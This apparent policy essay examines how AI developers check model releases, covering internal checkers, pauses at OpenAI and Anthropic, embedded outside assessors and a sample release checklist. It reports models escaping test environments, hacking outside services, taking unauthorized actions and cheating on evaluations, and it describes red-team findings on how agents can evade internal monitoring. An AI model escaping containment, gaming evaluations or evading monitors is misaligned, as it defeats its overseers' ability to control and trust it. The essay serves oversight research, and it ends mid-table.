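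The fallback made it much easier to refuse a release, since the company could launch something on the planned date whatever the testers found. It could not give the testers more time to find a problem. The representative was defending OpenAI's testing, so his account is not neutral.

### Microsoft's test in India

In an older case, the review board had no physical or legal control over the product. Microsoft describes a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, under procedures the two companies set up in 2021. Models that reached agreed capability levels were supposed to go through the board before their first release.

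In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance or the users' knowledge, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The article summarises an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

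If that account is right, Microsoft did not break the rule by forgetting it, because OpenAI's advice would have been a reminder. Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could go ahead without the board's approval. By contrast, the metal tent over the scalpel at Columbus Children's Hospital physically stopped the surgeon from starting. An AI developer could copy this by making a release impossible until the reviewer enters a key, although an executive could presumably order an engineer to remove the lock.

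In its description of the board, Microsoft cites GPT-4 as a model it put through the review. That could also be true, if the board examined the model before its wider launch in 2023. But someone who read only Microsoft's description would have thought the process had worked.

### Eleven months without the biological-weapon filters

Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. In August 2026, it disclosed that from that release until April 2026, the filters had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

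*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details from Anthropic's Risk Report. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic accepts that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

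A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so dangerous conversations left no alerts to review. It is unclear who first noticed the gap, but the usual monitoring is unlikely to have revealed it. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what people had asked.

Anthropic ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors and staff had typed in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, which means deliberately testing the models' defences. This is fairly reassuring, but a careful attacker would have tried to make the questions look innocent, and a model searching for harmful content could miss them.

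A simple check should have caught the fault. On each route people used to reach the models, someone could have sent a message that the filters ought to block, then confirmed that they blocked and recorded it. This would have taken minutes on each platform and required no judgement about biology. If the check had been on a release checklist in May 2025, the fault would probably have lasted days.

Anthropic had later chances to find the problem. Red-teamers were asking dangerous questions on these platforms as part of their job, so the filters should have been producing a steady stream of alerts, and anyone expecting those alerts would have found their absence strange. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published its own risk assessment. A reviewer who had asked for proof that each safeguard was running, and not just a description of it, might have found the problem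 then.

This looks like a lapse, because nobody seems to have argued that contractors should have unfiltered access. But it lasted eleven months at a company that had written a great deal about its safeguards.

Anthropic has since moved towards safeguards that don't depend on people's memory, though it did so after different incidents, in which its models gained access to outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) with weaker protections.

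Outsiders know about the filters because Anthropic chose to tell them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, credits the company for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, assuming it is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which is hard for outsiders to check.

### Who ordered OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, along with four other services. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyberattack abilities. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

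Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly explained the pause by writing that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, or whether a particular tester asked for one.

OpenAI had written down danger levels in advance, which probably made it easier to decide to slow Astra's release. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office quotes the company as saying "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OpenAI acted on that doubt without waiting for proof, whereas Thiokol's managers recommended launching Challenger despite doubt about the booster seals.

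In August, OpenAI also introduced a rule that comes closer to the Hopkins nurses' authority than anything in its release process. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, when monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

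Under this rule, staff who are unsure should stop, and they don't have to win an argument first. The rule covers dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and in Astra's case also during use, but it does not cover the decision to release a model that somebody thinks is unsafe.

Such a rule depends on the systems that enforce it, as a failure on 20 September showed. An agent in a training run reached the live internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported the failed shutdown. If the August rule applied to this run, staff should have stopped it about two hours earlier.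 They may have assumed that the system had already stopped it, whereas a nurse can see at once that a doctor has ignored her.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. The company's statement, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), identifies the decision-maker only as "we". The reason for the pause was clearer than in most of these cases. OpenAI's safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the model reached the internet, anyone who had read the safety case could see that the first assumption was false.

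### Anthropic's pauses and the influence of staff

In August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic took a different public position, arguing that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. But on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had temporarily halted some training and cybersecurity tests that summer, including outside organisations' tests of unreleased models.

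The larger decision came on 30 November, when chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety". The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

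News reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Ortutay described a delay in training, but Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that delays training could still release models it has already trained. If it pauses only general release, it could keep training new models and using them internally.

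The announcement also cost Anthropic little in the short term. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors may have been reacting to other things, such as rumours over the weekend about an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking. Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days earlier. The delay did take staff away from building models. Amodei said the company was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from that work to safety and security.

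Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He may be sincere, and the delay is some evidence that he is. But a chief executive who pauses on his own initiative can choose the date, the length and the explanation. Having to accept an employee's refusal two days before a launch is a much harder test.

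Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. This would be easier to check than a promise to stop, because even a junior employee could count the days and point out a violation. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version.

Staff may still have influenced these pauses indirectly. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, saying more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had already lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several others in senior safety or ethics roles. At least 394 of its employees had signed a petition calling for slower development. At Anthropic, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before its announcement.

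Employees who are hard to replace can therefore put pressure on executives even when the rules give them no veto. But a mass petition is too slow and too general to stop a particular release on a particular night, and when a checker resigns, the company has one fewer person who might object to the next release.

### The preparedness team and three dismissals

A checker needs some confidence that she won't lose her job over an awkward finding. Two events at OpenAI in 2026 are relevant here, and the company disputes the usual account of both.

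OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team, but the two accounts differ less than they seem to. The newspaper reported that OpenAI gave areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, which nobody disputes. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

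Nobody appears to have lost a job in the reorganisation. OpenAI says the specialists still report to someone responsible for safety rather than sales, which would be a reasonable arrangement. But no single team may now be responsible for noticing when a model is slightly worrying in three areas at once. The change also came at a bad time, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

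The dismissals are harder to assess. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who it said had broken rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Eight days later, Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's fuller defence. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", that it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what any of the three had done.

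The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes three quite different situations:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He told the public that OpenAI had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies as the investigation went on.
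- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. By the letter's account, board members and top executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

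They also deny leaking information to the press about new model designs. Balesni went further than the letter and wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more of it. The researchers have an interest in presenting themselves favourably, but they gave enough detail for OpenAI to contradict them, while OpenAI's account is too general for anyone to test. None of the three is known to have been trying to stop a release, so the case is not an example of a company punishing a checker for refusing to approve one.

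However, the effect on other checkers doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct OpenAI considered normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its policies, if they are as clear as it says. The researchers similarly asked for a plain statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

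California's protections would help only some people in this position, because they cover reports to the authorities or to managers but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. The Hopkins nurses, by contrast, knew which steps they could insist on and whom to page.

### Reviews that nobody publishes

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies, from people who fell out with them, or from reporters who spoke to one or the other. Companies publish some test results with their models but rarely publish what a reviewer recommended or who disagreed. The GPT-4o account exists largely because millions of users could see the fault within two days. A fault that users couldn't see might never have led to a public explanation.

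This makes it difficult to judge even the best-documented case. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has described its testers' unease about only one. If they raised no concerns about the other four, their unease was a strong warning, and overriding it was a serious mistake. But if they thought every update felt slightly off, and the other four caused no trouble, their unease was weak evidence of a problem with this one, and the decision to launch looks much more reasonable, even though it turned out badly. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often its testers object and what happens afterwards.

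Rep. Casar's office has asked Anthropic for some of this missing information. After the company's models got into outside systems during tests, the office sent a follow-up letter listing questions it said Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident could happen. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to look for incidents, but that review can't show whether an employee had raised the risk in a meeting months before.

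Like the accident inquiries, these cases can't show how often executives overrule checkers. They also include no clear example of a junior employee stopping a release against an executive's wishes. This may not happen, but outsiders could easily miss it if it did, because the company would fix the model and release it a few weeks later.

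## Outside assessors at AI developers

Outsiders can count the objections a company's staff raise only if the company lets them in. The main alternative to relying on employees is an *embedded assessment*, in which people from another organisation work inside a developer's offices, with access to its systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how this became company policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside assessors on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman then promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. OpenAI's first agreements, announced in November, give assessors much less access than that. These assessors investigate and report, but they cannot delay a release.

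### What the first visits found

Developers used to give outside testers mostly remote access to a nearly finished model, often shortly before its release. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, pointed out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from deeper access, but its point is sound. Someone who has only the model can't tell whether the company is monitoring what it does.

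METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In one, changing a single setting made Anthropic's system misclassify the activity of internal agents, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, but Anthropic's own staff had missed it too.

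The next visit was more frustrating. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and there were so many records that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A later three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring went better. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) described several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and disclosed that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The assessors had no power to order this, but they had found something closer to a lapse than to a disputed judgement, so OpenAI had little reason to argue.

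### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations. Mowshowitz's blog commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), sets out most of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training data, monitoring records, some researchers |
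| Goodfire | A model's internal workings during training | Its own analysis software, inside OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents |

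Apollo Research's assignment is the most like a checklist. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. Each claim is specific enough for evidence to contradict it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work on the assignment for four months.

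All four organisations are studying models or the methods OpenAI uses to watch and test them. None is assigned to check how OpenAI makes release decisions, the job Schuett proposed for internal auditors.

Critics think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, said the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome, because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but that it does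 not meet the September pledge.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from that of an independent checker. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but OpenAI's attempt to buy the firm gives it a conflict of interest that readers of its findings should know about.

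### What an assessor can do with bad news

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an assessor's rights. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Suppose they find in the third week that an unreleased model often deceives its users, and OpenAI plans to launch it ten days later.

Transluce could not warn the public, because its agreement forbids publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. It could tell its contact at OpenAI and then the executives. It could also go directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If the directors were convinced in time, they could delay the launch. Otherwise the launch would go ahead, and the committee would receive Transluce's complete findings later.

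Thiokol's engineers had no such route past their managers on the night before Challenger's launch. Transluce also has one advantage over OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, whose rejected advice doesn't have to reach the committee before a launch. However, the dispute procedure Transluce describes mainly covers disagreements about access, redactions and other working conditions. It sets no deadline for the committee to respond, and OpenAI doesn't have to wait for an answer.

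OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control, and it can tell readers whether the restrictions affected its conclusions and which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo has similar terms, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

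According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company misread its own test results, where it would mostly protect the company's reputation.

The rules on talking to staff matter most to an employed checker who wants outside help. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, they have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI has some reason for caution, because a casual remark may be wrong or reveal a trade secret. But an employee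 who fears retaliation is unlikely to approach the assessors if they have to involve OpenAI first.

### Who approves the report

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how an assessor can be candid without being fully independent. METR tried to measure how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure and relied partly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model had not reached the Critical level for speeding up AI research.

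OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. According to METR, both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of it. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

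There is no sign that OpenAI abused this right. But readers can judge only the evaluations that are published, and if a company blocked a damaging one, the assessor might not be free to tell anyone. METR accepted a related condition for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which the participating developers approved the non-public information it could disclose.

Even a government assessor may be unable to delay a release. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it. The institute doesn't depend on OpenAI for money, but it had no power to make the company wait. A release checklist could at least have recorded the missing confirmation, with a line for whether the outside tester had checked the safeguards that customers would get.

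Personal ties are another concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has published several findings that embarrassed developers, which is some evidence that the ties don't bias its work. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

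OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and *cooling-off periods*, which are required gaps between one job and the next. These gaps can stop an assessor from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor, which is the purpose Charnock and colleagues emphasise. They can also stop her from going easy on a company that might hire her, which is why American law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. A rule that covered only jobs with competitors would protect OpenAI's secrets but would not discourage assessors from going easy on OpenAI.

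Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The lack of payment removes one incentive that corrupted Gujarat's pollution auditors. But OpenAI chose the assessors, must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce needs that access to do its work and hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

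### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report under very different conditions. The first review, published in October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which included passages withheld from the public. They did not have the broader access to information that Anthropic has since promised its assessors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and according to the review, the conclusions did not change.

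METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave little credit to the safeguards or to the models' training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's access was limited, but some of the examples it saw, which were withheld from the public, led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

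For the November review, on the use of AI to speed up AI research, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and the private version of the report. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk had been low, but says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

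An outsider with good data was able to disagree in public on a close call like this, where motivated judgement is a particular risk. But both reviews appeared months after the models they covered went into use, so they could influence only later decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit based on a company's own summary deserves less trust than one based on its raw records, yet a press release can describe both as independent review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear:

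- **AAL-1** is the best of existing practice as of January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information. They depend less on the company's statements and examine its risks as a whole.
- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust and covers the company's systems and procedures more fully.
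- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Anthropic's missing biological-weapon filters illustrate the levels. An auditor at AAL-1 might have read a correct description of the filters and tested them on the public version of a model. At AAL-2, she might have asked for proof that the filters were running on every platform, including the contractors'. At AAL-4, she could also have been sure that the company had not hidden a platform from her.

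The OpenAI pilots probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Transluce will see unreleased models and internal safety documents, which is more access than most outside testers have had, but each assessor examines a small part of the company. METR's October review was closer to AAL-1, because it relied on a single document that Anthropic wrote.

Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if developers followed the advice. But Brundage and his co-authors also propose restraints on auditors, including a body to audit them and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, so that nobody could keep citing an audit of a model that engineers had since retrained.

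### Bills that would change who decides

Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers to use qualified independent evaluators, and that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Neither rule, as they describe it, lets the outsider stop a release, and they don't ask for that power in their own recommendations. They want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route to the board for serious concerns.

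Members of Congress have gone further, but as of 4 December 2026 none of their proposals was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
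- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act and objects that it would have displaced a great deal of state law.

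Government evaluators would have a clear advantage over METR or Transluce, because a developer could not decline to invite them back. Schiff's bill would make a bigger change by requiring the developer to get approval before proceeding. At present, an outsider has to find a problem and persuade someone to act on it before release, much like the engineers who had to prove that Challenger was not ready. But a regulator can side with the company, as FAA managers did with Boeing, and it would need enough expert staff to avoid approving or delaying everything.

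### What employees can do better

Employed checkers have advantages over outside assessors. They are there every day, can read the Slack channels that OpenAI's assessors can't, and may hear about a change to a model while an engineer is still considering it. They also know how the company's systems fit together, which an outside assessor has to learn before she can find much wrong with them. Charnock and colleagues point out that few organisations are qualified to do this work.

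Speed matters even more near a launch. If engineers change a model the evening before its release, an employee can compare the version numbers that night. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to clear a security alert, and an assessor who must request access to the relevant records could easily wait longer than that for a reply.

People who work with a system every day can stop noticing its faults, as METR's discovery at Anthropic suggests. The employee also answers to the executive who wants the launch. Outside assessors could help with both problems by repeating a sample of the employees' tests and reading staff's written objections, but staff would have to be free to contact the assessors without telling the company first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in the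 developers' decisions. An employee's objection can be ignored too, but she can at least make it before the model ships.

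## A release checklist worked through with numbers

Technology companies wrote checklists for AI products years before most of today's safety frameworks existed. Many covered fairness, such as whether a hiring tool favoured some groups of applicants. When researchers asked employees about these lists, they heard complaints that would be familiar to hospital nurses.

### The squeaky wheel

Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They held 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness problems, drafted a checklist, and revised it after two rounds of workshops.

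At the time, fairness checks mostly depended on individuals who happened to care. One participant said the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to speak up, so the only way to do it was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another, whose competitors shipped something every week, said "I get paid to go fast". A third had heard senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which is easier for senior people to say.

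Participants hoped a checklist would make objecting an ordinary part of the job. One wanted everybody to have a "big red button", an idea from software security, without whoever pressed it becoming known as "the stop-ship person".

The most encouraging example came from accessibility, which means making products usable by disabled people. One participant said that once the company had a clear list of accessibility checks, it didn't matter if only one person asked for them. Teams still shipped products with accessibility problems for a while, but "now they definitely block shipping". This is one person's account, but it describes employees of a technology company delaying a product because of an item on a written list.

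Madaio and colleagues wrote their checklist items mainly to start discussions. Teams had to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms. Some participants had feared that pass marks would be easy to game, and the list set none. This design is sensible for fairness, because people disagree about what the word means, but it makes the list very hard to enforce. A team that has talked for ten minutes can say it has scrutinized its plans, and a junior employee can't show otherwise.

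A follow-up study found that practitioners were unsure who should enforce the checklist. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt it to their own products. Several wondered whether an "approver" should decide when a team had properly completed an item, but most knew of no colleague with the expertise. One didn't know who had the final authority to decide whether to go ahead. Another said the checklist was for people "engaging in good faith" and had no method for getting a company to do that.

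Companies have organised their responsible AI work more formally since 2020. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found a shift from improvised work by individual advocates to specialist jobs and, in some organisations, compulsory checklists and internal audits. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Only two studies ran controlled experiments, so this research is much better evidence of what employees think about checklists than of whether checklists change what companies ship.

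### Eight items for a release

If a junior employee will enforce a release checklist, most of its items should be like handwashing, where any observer would give the same answer. The list should also be short. Madaio and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who missed critical actions because they skipped or combined items that seemed to duplicate other checks.

The eight items below are an illustration and not any company's list.

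| Item | What the checker looks at | Can someone who isn't the decision-maker enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The required tests cover the exact version about to ship | The version identifier in the test records and in the release | Yes |
| 2. The checker has every required result, including failures | The list of required tests, against the raw result files | Yes |
| 3. The filters work on every route to the model | A message sent on each route that the filters should block and record | Yes, if the list of routes is complete |
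| 4. The limits are the ones the company set before testing | The dates on the limits and on the first results | Yes |
| 5. Every written objection has a written reply | The objections and the replies | Yes, but only that a reply exists |
| 6. The board's safety committee has had the full report and the objections for five working days | The delivery record | Yes |
| 7. The results support the company's view of what the model can do | The results and the argument built on them | No, only that a named reviewer has given a written opinion |
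| 8. The remaining risk is acceptable | The decision-maker's reasons for going ahead | No, only that signed reasons exist |

Item 1 fails if engineers retrain a model after its tests. The checker doesn't have to know whether the change was dangerous. The company can rerun the tests or ship the version it already tested.

Mismatches like this are probably common, since Deng and colleagues report that teams struggle to keep documentation up to date when models change quickly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample text for developers rather than a recommendation. Under it, the developer runs lighter tests after each round of post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. A developer that ran these tests would have at least some new results after a late change.

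Item 3 depends on someone knowing all the routes. Anthropic's filters were missing from platforms for contractors, which a list of public products would have left out. A checker would do better to build the list of routes from records of who is sending requests to the model.

For item 5, OpenAI could borrow from its own guidelines for training runs. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, someone other than the author of the safety argument must write a dissent report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. These guidelines don't cover releases, and the vetoes belong to senior leaders. But a dissent report would be just as useful before a release, and a junior checker could easily confirm that someone had written one and someone else had answered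 it.

Items 7 and 8 are different because two honest people can look at the same evidence and disagree. Developers increasingly put such judgements into safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case applies to a particular use of a system. A checker can therefore confirm that the argument exists and covers the planned release. But whether the risk is "acceptable" depends on how much harm a person would tolerate for a given benefit. If the checker had the final word on that, she would become the decision-maker, and the company would need somebody else to check her.

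She can still insist that the decision-maker write down the reasons before the launch. This is a modest request, since some regulatory frameworks already require companies to give their reasons for proceeding in reports on their models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

The reviewer for item 7 should have no part in the launch. Amazon's framework leaves this out. Its testers report any model that crosses a danger threshold to senior executives, including the one in charge of model development, and senior leaders make the go/no-go decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Amazon 10 per cent on whether it has designated people to advise and challenge management, because the framework lists reviewers but doesn't clearly give anyone that job.

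Published checklists often mix the two kinds of item. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contains a list for organisations that want to use AI agents. One item is whether the organisation has a system for recording what the agent does, which anyone can confirm by opening the log. Another is whether it has "characterized failure modes specific to your domain". Few managers would answer no, and an outsider would find it hard to dispute a yes.

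The checker should go through the list before staff begin using the model widely and again before the public release. The checker should also recheck items 1 and 3 in the last few hours before release, because an engineer can change a version or a filter setting overnight.

### Noticing, stopping and holding

A missed item gets corrected only if the checker notices it, calls a stop, and the stop holds until someone has done the item. So:

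chance of correction = chance that she notices × chance that she calls a stop, having noticed × chance that the stop holds, once called

The figures in the next table are assumptions. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI releases, and the fieldwork on nurses describes incidents but doesn't give rates.

| Missed item | Notices | Calls a stop | Stop holds | Corrected |
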